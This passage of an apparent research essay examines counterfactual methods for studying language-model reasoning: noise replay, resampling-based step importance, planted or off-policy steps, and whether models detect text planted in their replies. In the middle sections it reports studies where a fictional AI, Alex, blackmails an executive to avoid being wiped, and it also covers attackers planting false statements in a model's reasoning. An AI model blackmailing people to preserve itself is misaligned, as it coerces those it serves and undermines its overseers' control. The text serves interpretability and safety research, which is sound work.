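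Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurred, so with the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random point was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, that interval belongs to outcome 3, but if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it belongs to outcome 4. Switching to outcome 3 violates stability, because outcome 3 became less likely while the probability of outcome 2 stayed the same.

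We can produce every row of the earlier table this way. A sampler that puts the right answer first on the line after both s and s′ gives 30%. One that draws a new point for each step gives 42%. One that puts the right answer first after s and last after s′ gives 60%. All three samplers answer correctly 70% of the time after s and 40% after s′.

The software running a model uses a particular sampler, so there is a definite answer to what the model would have written with the same random numbers. But an engineer could change that answer by swapping in another sampler, without changing the probability of any text. The answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model reasons.

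Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise by citing the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice. In that model, each option has a fixed score, independent noise from one common distribution is added to each score, and the highest total wins. Among samplers of this form, only Gumbel-max reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two options. But samplers of other forms can produce the same probabilities, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent. Stability doesn't single out Gumbel-max either, because other samplers satisfy it. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

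Replay is still useful for estimating average effects, which don't depend on this choice. If the outcomes pair up as in the first row of the table, an experimenter can estimate the 30-point difference just as precisely with fewer than half the pairs of runs that independent noise would require.

### Stories, incomes and the Louvre

Chatzi and colleagues built Gumbel-max replay for two models with 8 billion parameters. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magic island and loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the old noise, it followed the original for two more sentences, but the new name had shifted the probabilities enough to change the ending, and Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

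They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 ordinary prompts. Replay kept the rest of the text closer to the original than new noise did, though less so with the sampler that uses points on a line than with Gumbel-max.

In a third experiment, the models invented census records. In the 114 records from Llama 3, men and women had the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues then switched each person's sex and replayed the noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most men, and stayed the same or rose for most women. Fresh rollouts could also estimate the average change, but the number of people whose income stays exactly the same depends partly on the sampler.

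Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model rather than the text. They applied methods meant to alter one aspect of a model's behavior, then examined how unrelated sentences would have read if the altered model had written them. The original model continued 500 Wikipedia openings, and the altered model continued the same openings using the noise inferred from the original continuations.

MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change a particular fact, was the most precise method, but the edit distance between the original and counterfactual sentences was still 10% to 15%. After an edit that moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand, the model also moved a moth from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Steering the model's activations toward honesty or a different gender changed the text more, as did training the model to follow instructions. Small differences build up as a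 text continues, so these distances reflect both the size of the first change and how far the later text drifted.

Another MEMIT edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of 75 sentences that had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, 54.6% now put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The edit may have worked better than the second figure suggests, because three of the 13 prompts already contained "Paris" and noise that fits a sentence about Paris tends to favor Paris again.

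### Keeping the meaning instead of the words

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object mainly to this preference for the observed token. They imagine a text adventure in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Replaying the noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, even though the first choice was cautious.

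The method carries over the meaning of the action. It first classifies the observed action, here as cautious, and infers the noise that would explain this category. It then uses the same noise to determine the category in the new scene. Finally, it samples an action from that category in proportion to how likely the model is to take it. This requires only samples from the model, with no access to its internals.

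In one test, GPT-2 XL wrote 250 short biographies and was then steered from male toward female subjects. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the paper's method and 40% with token replay. Changing a word in the prompts for Reddit comments changed the most likely emotion in 2% of cases with the paper's method and 32% with token replay. These comparisons favor the paper's method by design, because it carries over the category that each test measures.

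The method also leaves researchers to choose a convention, which means deciding which categories matter and how noise selects among them. If the categories for a chain of thought were "right" and "wrong", r with stable noise would be 30% however many tokens the model wrote before answering, whereas token replay could give 42% for the same model.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to generate improved versions of students' essays that stay close to the originals. It infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the essay, then has the model generate a higher-scoring version using that noise multiplied by a factor β. Raising β keeps the new version closer to the original. This is a sensible use of replay because the new version only needs to be a helpful example, not an accurate prediction of what the student would have written.

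### Necessary and sufficient steps

The share r is also known as the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines it along with two related quantities. In our example, the probability of necessity is the chance that a run that succeeded with s would have failed with s′, which is the 43% to 86% given above. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a run that failed with s′ would have succeeded with s, which is between 50% and 100%. The paper cites Pearl's result that, in general, only such ranges can be determined.

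*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses PNS to decide which steps to remove from a chain. Let S be the original chain, S′ the chain with one step altered and the later steps rewritten, and y the correct answer. Then

PNS = P(answer is y with S, and not y with S′).

The paper gives two ways to calculate this from forced runs. Under monotonicity, it equals the difference in accuracy between S and S′. If S always leads to the correct answer, it equals 1 − P(y | do(S′)), even without monotonicity. The second result is correct because, when every run succeeds with S, any run that fails with S′ would have succeeded with S.

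The method relies on the second result, but it concludes from a single correct answer that S always works. A chain that works 70% of the time would pass this check seven times out of ten. If accuracy after the change were 40%, the formula would then return 60%, the top of the possible range, even if the true value were 30%.

A complete chain may well lead to the right answer every time, because it often states the answer at the end. But then the comparison covers more than one step, since S keeps its later steps while the model rewrites those in S′. Suppose an experimenter "replaces" a step with an exact copy and the model gets the right answer in 70% of its rewritten chains. The formula gives this step a PNS of 30%, even though the step is unchanged.

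The estimate departs from the definition in other ways. A second model scores the altered chains for coherence and logic as well as for the final answer, so the result is not simply a rate of wrong answers. The rewritten part must differ in meaning from the original, which prevents the model from recovering the same reasoning. In some experiments, a different model writes the continuation, so the score partly reflects how well that model performs without the step.

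Pruning by these scores nevertheless produced much shorter chains. In one setup with Qwen models, chains for GSM8K problems shrank from 114 to 27 tokens on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The procedure takes the correct answers as input, so the rise in accuracy is hard to interpret. Training a new model on the pruned chains is a fairer test. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way used 37% fewer tokens on 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned chains raised accuracy more, to 81.6%, but did not shorten the model's answers.

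## Which replacement text counts as the same intervention

To test whether doubt changes a model's answer, an experimenter has to write a specific expression of doubt into the chain, such as "But I'm not sure" or "Wait, let me check the tens column." The choice of wording matters for two of the premises listed earlier: that the forced value is well defined, and that the model could have written the replacement itself.

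### One label, many sentences

Statisticians call the first of these premises consistency. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), it requires that the treatment has no other versions, or none that matter for the outcome. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers both mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner. If the two groups fare differently, starting has no single effect.

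Text often breaks this rule. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of two texts about a candidate that share the feature "mentions military service", but only one adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged. Readers are very unlikely to respond to both in the same way.

Forcing one exact sentence involves no such ambiguity. The trouble starts when the conclusion is about a category, such as doubt. The effect then depends on how often the experimenter uses each wording w, which we can write as a distribution g:

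P(y | h, do(doubt)) = Σ g(w | h) · P(y | h, do(S = w)).

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) applies this approach to texts in general. It defines the effect of one attribute as an average over a stated distribution of the remaining wording.

Suppose a model adding 204 and 443 has just written "0 + 4 = 5" in the tens line. It recovers and answers 647 in 20% of runs if the next sentence is "I'm not sure", and in 90% if the next sentence is "Let me check the tens column". An experimenter who uses each sentence half the time will report 55%. But suppose that when the model expresses doubt here on its own, it writes "I'm not sure" 80% of the time and the other sentence 20% of the time. It then answers 647 in only 34% of those runs. Both figures are correct, for different choices of g.

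Even a paraphrase can change the result. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, had a second model reword the first part of a chain while keeping its content, then let the original model continue. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% in ordinary reasoning to about 8% after the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed high, but it fell more consistently than after any of six other edits, some of which inserted errors. Seven of the nine models also wrote chains 22% to 62% shorter.

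The comparison with the other edits isn't quite fair, because the paraphrase covered everything up to the cut and the others changed only one step. Still, the paraphrase had the same content as the original, and the models continued it differently. It seems to have lost the original's hedges and second thoughts, and the models continued in the more confident style.

Nikankin and colleagues paraphrased one step at a time and left the rest of the chain intact, which made little difference. Deleting the step also made little difference, so the result probably reflects how much of the step's content the other steps repeat, rather than showing that wording generally doesn't matter.

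### Text the model would not write

The other premise is related to positivity, the statistical requirement that every value under comparison have some chance of occurring in every situation, or P(S = s | h) > 0. For example, if doctors never give the mild treatment to severely ill patients, medical records can't show how it would affect those patients.

An experimenter with a language model does not have this problem, even when positivity fails in the strict sense. Samplers often drop the least likely tokens. Macar and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. A sentence that needs a dropped token has no chance of appearing, but the experimenter can still paste it in and measure what follows.

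The measurement may be of little interest. If a model would write a sentence only once in a million runs, its behavior after that sentence explains almost nothing about its ordinary runs.

Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text after the preceding steps, and off-policy if not. Because the label depends on the preceding steps, they count a sentence from one of the model's own chains as off-policy when they move it into a different chain.

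### Letting the model supply the alternatives

One way to address both problems is to let the model write the replacement. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. They cut the chain before each sentence Sᵢ and sampled 100 continuations, each beginning with a new sentence Tᵢ. They then compared the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that kept Sᵢ.

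Often the new sentence has much the same meaning as the old one and so reveals little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues converted both sentences into vectors with a language model and kept only the continuations in which the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.8, the median for all such pairs. The importance of a sentence is then

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

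where A is the answer when the chain keeps Sᵢ, A′ is the answer after resampling, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ).

The importance is zero if the distribution of answers is the same with the sentence as with the alternatives. If the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time with the alternatives, and only one wrong answer is possible, the importance is 0.51.

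This design settles the choice of g. The alternatives follow the model's own distribution at that point, restricted to sentences with a different meaning:

g(t | h) = P(t | h) / P(Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ | h).

Every alternative is a sentence the model wrote at that position. Discarding those similar to the original does not bias the comparison, because the filter depends only on the replacement and not on anything after it.

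Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, were the most important on average. Calculations and recalled facts were less important, though calculations were the most common kind of sentence, at about a third of the total. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results. When Bogdan and colleagues instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations ranked highest.

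In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and it then usually reaches the correct answer of 19. Sentence 13 contains no calculation, so forcing an immediate answer does not reveal its role. Bogdan and Macar add in a post about the work that people will often fail to pick out such sentences just by reading a chain.

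The low scores for calculations should be interpreted cautiously, because a model that has decided to convert a number to decimal will nearly always do the conversion. If it skips one line of the calculation, it can write that line next. The scores are also imprecise when the model almost always writes the same thing. If only four of 100 new sentences differ in meaning from the original, the estimate of accuracy without the sentence uses only four runs and has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations differ.

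### Steps the model would have taken anyway

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid the filter by comparing a step with whatever the model would have written, including the same step again. They use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(h, s) = P(original answer | h, s) − P(original answer | h).

Unlike the divergence, the advantage shows whether a step moves the model toward or away from its final answer, and it does not measure shifts between other answers.

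The two approaches can disagree sharply about a predictable step. Let m be the chance that the model writes the step or an equivalent one. Let a be the probability of the original answer after such a step, and b its probability after a different one. Then

A = a − [m · a + (1 − m) · b] = (1 − m) · (a − b).

With m = 0.9, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, replacing the step with something different lowers the probability by 0.6, but the advantage is only 0.06. Du and colleagues accept this, arguing that a step in evaluating a logical expression may be necessary for the solution and still add no information about how the run will end. Their measure is better at finding the moments when a run's prospects changed, but worse at finding the steps that a solution depends on.

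They then asked whether a reader could find those moments in the text. Two sentences from one chain on a geometry problem show why this is difficult. The probability of the model's final answer does not change after a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup, but it rises from about 52% to 94% after one about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences express doubt, but they occur at different points in the chain, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

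For the main test, Du and colleagues used 1,800 responses that a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave to 180 mathematics problems. They sampled 50 continuations at each step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this criterion. They asked four language models with up to 32 billion parameters to rate the steps, and also trained the same models to do so. The score below is the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels come from a limited number of continuations.

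| Responses that end in | Trained judges | Ceiling set by sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 | About 0.6 |
| A correct answer | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Without training, even the best judge scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Results may be better for wrong answers partly because the consequential step is often the line that states the answer, which is easy to spot. Larger untrained judges did better, so a current frontier model might outperform these. Training a larger judge improved results only a little further, which suggests that some of the information is not in the text. How much a step changes the outcome depends on what else the model might have written, and a transcript doesn't show that.

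Du and colleagues also gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 descriptions of disputed behavior and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. When the prompt didn't suggest a verdict, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when it did. The model nearly always agreed with the suggested verdict. A sentence that openly mentions the suggestion can therefore have almost no advantage, because the prompt has already determined the answer.

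### When the replaced content comes back

A model can also replace a step and then write the original idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues studied this in a fictional scenario where an AI system called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence.

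They measure a sentence's resilience by the number of times they have to intervene before its content stays away:

1. Cut the chain at the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, cut the chain there and sample again.
4. Stop when nothing in the new continuation is similar enough, or after a set number of attempts.

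Macar and colleagues found that statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, while plans and remarks about Kyle's weaknesses tended to come back.

They also defined a stricter importance score, which compares the original distribution of answers with

p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i),

the distribution among continuations in which the content never returns. This could mean two things. An experimenter could intervene each time the content reappears, or could simply select the continuations in which it happened not to. Let hⱼ be the text before sentence j, and cⱼ the chance that sentence j repeats the content. A continuation without the content then has one of these probabilities:

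intervening: Π P(tⱼ | hⱼ) / (1 − cⱼ)

selecting: Π P(tⱼ | hⱼ) / P(content never returns).

An experimenter who intervenes keeps the runs that were about to repeat the idea and makes them continue without it. Selection instead discards those runs, so the sample is made up of runs that were going to say something else.

Suppose an experimenter removes a plan to blackmail Kyle, and half of the runs then become conciliatory while the other half stay hostile. The conciliatory runs never return to the plan, and 10% of them end in blackmail in some other way. The hostile runs return to the plan 90% of the time, and 70% of them would end in blackmail even if the experimenter kept the plan out. Intervening to keep the plan out of every run gives a blackmail rate of (10% + 70%) / 2 = 40%. Selecting only the runs that don't return to the plan gives about 15%, because it keeps all the conciliatory runs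 but only a tenth of the hostile ones.

The appendix of *Thought Branches* makes clear that resilience counts real interventions. The procedure would match the first formula exactly if it went back to the earliest similar sentence instead of the closest one. The importance score, however, relies on selection, because its formula conditions on later events and the text describes picking out the continuations from which the content is absent. This selection creates the same kind of bias as discarding runs in which a model corrects a planted error. The bias would be small if the pool contained only the last continuation from each completed series of interventions, since few of those would be excluded.

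The bias matters most for content that often reappears. Macar and colleagues report that plans are hard to remove, but that removing them has large effects. Selection could exaggerate those effects, because the few runs in which a plan never reappears may be the ones that had already changed direction.

Their finding about survival is more reliable because statements about survival rarely return after removal, so selection discards few samples. The measured importance of these statements was also only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a change of about four percentage points. Inserting new statements about survival also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues caution that a model's activations could still represent a motive that these sentences do not convey.

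### Handwritten and resampled doubts

To compare on-policy and off-policy text, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model from blackmail, or from exposing private information in a similar whistleblowing scenario. The sentences raised doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's chains, or taken from different chains by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations from the model at the chosen point and kept sentences that came close to the intended meaning.

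The three off-policy kinds of insertion had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar whether the insertions were at the five most important positions in each chain or at random ones.

Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and classified the immediate response. They repeated this with mathematics problems:

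| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

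How often the replacement sentences changed the model's plan is hard to reconcile with the outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% against 67.4%), yet they barely changed how often the model blackmailed Kyle. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often.

Part of the explanation may be that a "plan shift" can go in any direction. In one example, the model notes that only Kyle can start the wipe. After a handwritten question about whether this is the right approach, it considers exposing Kyle's affair to get him removed, which is a new plan but not a gentler one. The shift may also be brief, since the classification covers only a sentence or two and the model can return to its old plan afterwards. Comparing how often runs with a plan shift end in blackmail for each sentence source would test both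 explanations.

Macar and colleagues explain this differently in a presentation of the work. They say that off-policy text triggers error correction and that the model ignores or overwrites it as foreign or irrelevant. That may well happen, but this experiment cannot isolate it. Who wrote a step makes no difference, so resampled and handwritten sentences can differ in their effects only because of their wording or where they appear.

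The handwritten and resampled sentences differ in how closely they fit the context. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere in a chain of thought, whereas the resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, that Jessica, Kyle's affair partner, might have his passcode. Resampling can also produce a doubt only where the model sometimes generates one, so the resampled sentences may come more often from points where the model was already uncertain.

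In a further test, sentences chosen by an AI agent that could see token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of the individual tokens. A simpler explanation may be that the agent's sentences were likely but vague.

The experiment shows that stock expressions of doubt are poor substitutes for the doubts a model writes itself. A researcher who tests only stock expressions could wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence on whether the model blackmails.

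### When unusual text is what matters

Sometimes the question is how a model responds to text it would never write. A faulty tool may return nonsense in the middle of the model's reasoning, or an attacker may plant a false statement there. An experiment that tests whether the model recovers can therefore use text the model would not have produced.

Von Recum and colleagues tested this with their six other edits. Three added a correct step written by another model, a wrong step or a false mathematical statement. Two replaced a step with a random Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated chain, and one filled a third of a step with random characters. They made each edit at five points in the chain and sampled eight continuations. For nearly every problem, most of the nine models still answered correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. Models recovered less well from early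 edits, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well overall.

Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made every model's chains at least 53% longer. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after the opening of an unrelated chain, inserted a tenth of the way through the reasoning, raised the share of problems with at least five correct answers by about 20 percentage points.

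The mathematics, science and logic tests used only problems that all nine models could already solve, so it is unclear how well the models recover on problems near the limit of their abilities. The experiment also still depends on a choice of wording. Its "irrelevant text" consists of paragraphs drawn at random from part of Wikipedia, whereas an attacker would choose text more carefully.

Off-policy text is also useful when a model's output hardly varies. A model that is good at addition will write "0 + 4 = 4" in the tens line almost every time, so resampling rarely produces a wrong line for comparison, and the experimenter has to write one.

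## What a forced step tells the model besides its content

An experimenter who writes "0 + 4 = 5" in the tens line of 204 + 443 changes one digit of the working. The new line is also evidence that whoever wrote the text gets easy sums wrong, and it contradicts the question a few lines above. The model's answer can depend on that evidence and on the contradiction, as well as on the digit. If it does, the fourth premise, that forcing a step leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged, is in doubt.

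A planted line has the same effect as an identical line the model wrote itself. But the model may work differently in a run with a wrong line than in a run with the correct one, and nearly all ordinary runs have the correct one.

### Steps as evidence about their writer

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Those people had knowledge and habits that the text doesn't state, so a good predictor guesses at both from what they have written so far. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how these guesses go wrong once the predictor starts to act.

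Their example is a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these games, which list the box opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. When the expert opens box 1, the model can safely predict a prize, because the expert's choice reveals θ:

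P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It knows nothing about θ, so its choice carries no information and the true chance of a prize is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2.

A model that treats its own choice like one of the expert's will still use the first formula, so it will predict a prize with certainty whichever box it opened. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They give the example of a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own sentence as evidence that they are.

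The remedy is to learn from what an action leads to and ignore the fact that one took it. After action a and observation o, the correct update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a),

which leaves out the factor P(a | θ) that an observer of the expert would include. If θ is visible from the start, the two updates agree, because the choice has nothing left to reveal.

The earlier proof that forcing and conditioning agree once the prefix is fixed still holds, because nothing outside the text influences both the model's next step and its answer. The self-delusion arises because the people who wrote the training text had unstated knowledge that influenced both their steps and their answers. A model that has learned to predict these writers gives a planted step the same weight as if one of them had written it.

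### A careful writer and a careless one

Suppose a model has learned from solutions written half by careful writers and half by careless ones. Careful writers make an error in 2% of their steps and reach the right answer 95% of the time. Careless writers make an error in 30% of their steps and reach the right answer 50% of the time. An experimenter forces an error into the first step of a new solution. Suppose also that this error would not make either kind of writer less likely to be right, perhaps because it is in a side remark that no later step uses.

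The model's probability that the writer is careless rises from 50% to

0.5 · 0.30 / (0.5 · 0.30 + 0.5 · 0.02) = 94%.

The model's predicted accuracy was 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%. After the planted error, it falls to 0.06 · 95% + 0.94 · 50%, or about 53%. If the model samples its continuation from these predictions, it will be right about 53% of the time. A predictor that treated the error as planted would have kept predicting 72.5%.

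Experimenters usually compare against a run that has a correct step in the same place. A correct step is mild evidence that the writer is careful and raises accuracy to 76%, so the experimenter will report a 23-point effect for the step.

The experimenter held the prompt fixed, as the first premise requires, but could not control what the model inferred about the writer. That inference is a mediator between the step and the answer rather than a confounder, because it depends only on the text. The 23 points are therefore a causal effect of the text on the model's answer, but they do not come from the calculation in the step.

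Earlier steps can settle the matter before the experimenter intervenes:

| Steps so far | Probability of a careless writer | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 72.5% |
| One error | 94% | 53% |
| Ten correct steps | 3% | 93.5% |
| Ten correct steps, then one error | 34% | 80% |
| Twenty correct steps, then one error | 2% | 94% |

By this reasoning, planted errors should do the most damage early in a chain. Von Recum and colleagues observed this, though it could also be because an early error leaves more of the problem for the model to get wrong.

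### Harmless errors in real models

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this example in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error does not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

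They then rewrote the model's earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they also got worse as errors increased. These models could not add more than six numbers at once without written working, so the drop can hardly be due to them recomputing the true total, which would have lowered their score.

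Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift toward a personality that makes errors, which is the same explanation as the careless writer. Simply imitating the recent turns would produce the same results in this experiment. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit imitation better. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and the new errors had a structure similar to the old ones, whereas a general expectation of carelessness would produce errors of all kinds. The effect persisted even when the model had successfully checked the earlier attempt.

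A planted passage can have this kind of influence even if it contains no error. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a "Yes" or "No" in the model's earlier turn and measures how much this shifts the model's answer to a different question.

Some training seems to remove the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before each reply, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was all correct or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to get the task right rather than produce the most likely continuation. But they also start each turn without their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. The result is little evidence about an error in the middle of one continuous chain, where everything the model has written stays in its context.

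### Uncertainty after one's own words

A planted step can also differ from what the model itself would have written. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models react to this difference. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy while reading its own. Overall, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

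The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 for those with about 70 billion. To see where it comes from, G. and Lindsey compared four versions of one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3:

| Training so far | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Predicting text | No |
| Imitating example responses | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | Everywhere |
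| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Everywhere, with a wider gap |

None of this requires a model to represent who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey appended single tokens to a fixed context and found that entropy afterwards depended on how unexpected the token was. If S is the token's surprise, meaning the negative log of its probability, then the change in entropy was roughly

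ΔH / H = α · (S − H) / H + β.

A token that is more surprising than average makes the model's next predictions less certain. The constant β was strongly negative in chat format and near zero elsewhere, so in a chat the predictions became more certain even after tokens of average surprise. G. and Lindsey also found internal directions that track surprise, and shifting the model's activations along them raised or lowered entropy.

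Whether forced words are foreign to a model depends on the prompt before them. The request "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" leaves the topic open, but in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the topic is usually fixed before the first word of the reply. If an experimenter starts the reply with "Haggis is", the model's entropy over the rest of the reply is higher than when the same words follow a request to describe haggis. This happened in all eight subject areas tested. The version of the model without instruction training showed the reverse, so the openness of the request cannot fully explain the difference.

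G. and Lindsey conclude that a model behaves differently after a planted opening than it does naturally. In an experiment on reasoning steps, the two arms can therefore differ in the model's uncertainty as well as in the step's content. A more uncertain model will give more varied answers, and the experimenter may attribute some of them to the step's content.

### Detecting a planted passage

Some models can also report that someone has planted text in their replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters. They kept questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. Then they planted reasoning that favored the other option, let the model continue, and asked in a further turn whether any of the earlier text was not its own.

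Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they were, and never flagged a genuine one. It did best with planted reasoning. There it returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time, but often without identifying the passage as foreign:

| Claude Opus 4.5 after planted reasoning | Follows the planted reasoning | Returns to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
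| Says the text was planted | 11% | 24% |
| Says the text was its own | 40% | 25% |

A model can return to its usual preference without detecting that the reasoning was planted, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can answer it from there, along the direct path. Other results from Wang and colleagues support this. Having another model rephrase the planted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Whether they followed it depended heavily on whether the planted text argued for or against their usual choice.

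Detection rates depend heavily on how one asks. Under the most favorable conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of planted reasoning. But when Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they did so rarely. Superficial cues also matter. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them affected how often it said it hadn't written the text.

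Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found much weaker detection in four large open models. They altered half of the chains and told the models that a chain might have been altered. Accuracy was usually only slightly above 50%, and often indistinguishable from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a chain. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own chains than to those of other models, which suggests that they respond to oddities in the reasoning rather than to an unfamiliar style.

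When Napa and colleagues inserted one irrelevant step and told the models they had done so, the models located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. When the researchers paraphrased or deleted a step instead, the models found the right place in only a few percent of cases.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected something. This bias can't explain the results with Claude Opus 4.5, which raised no false alarms, but it could distort comparisons between other models.

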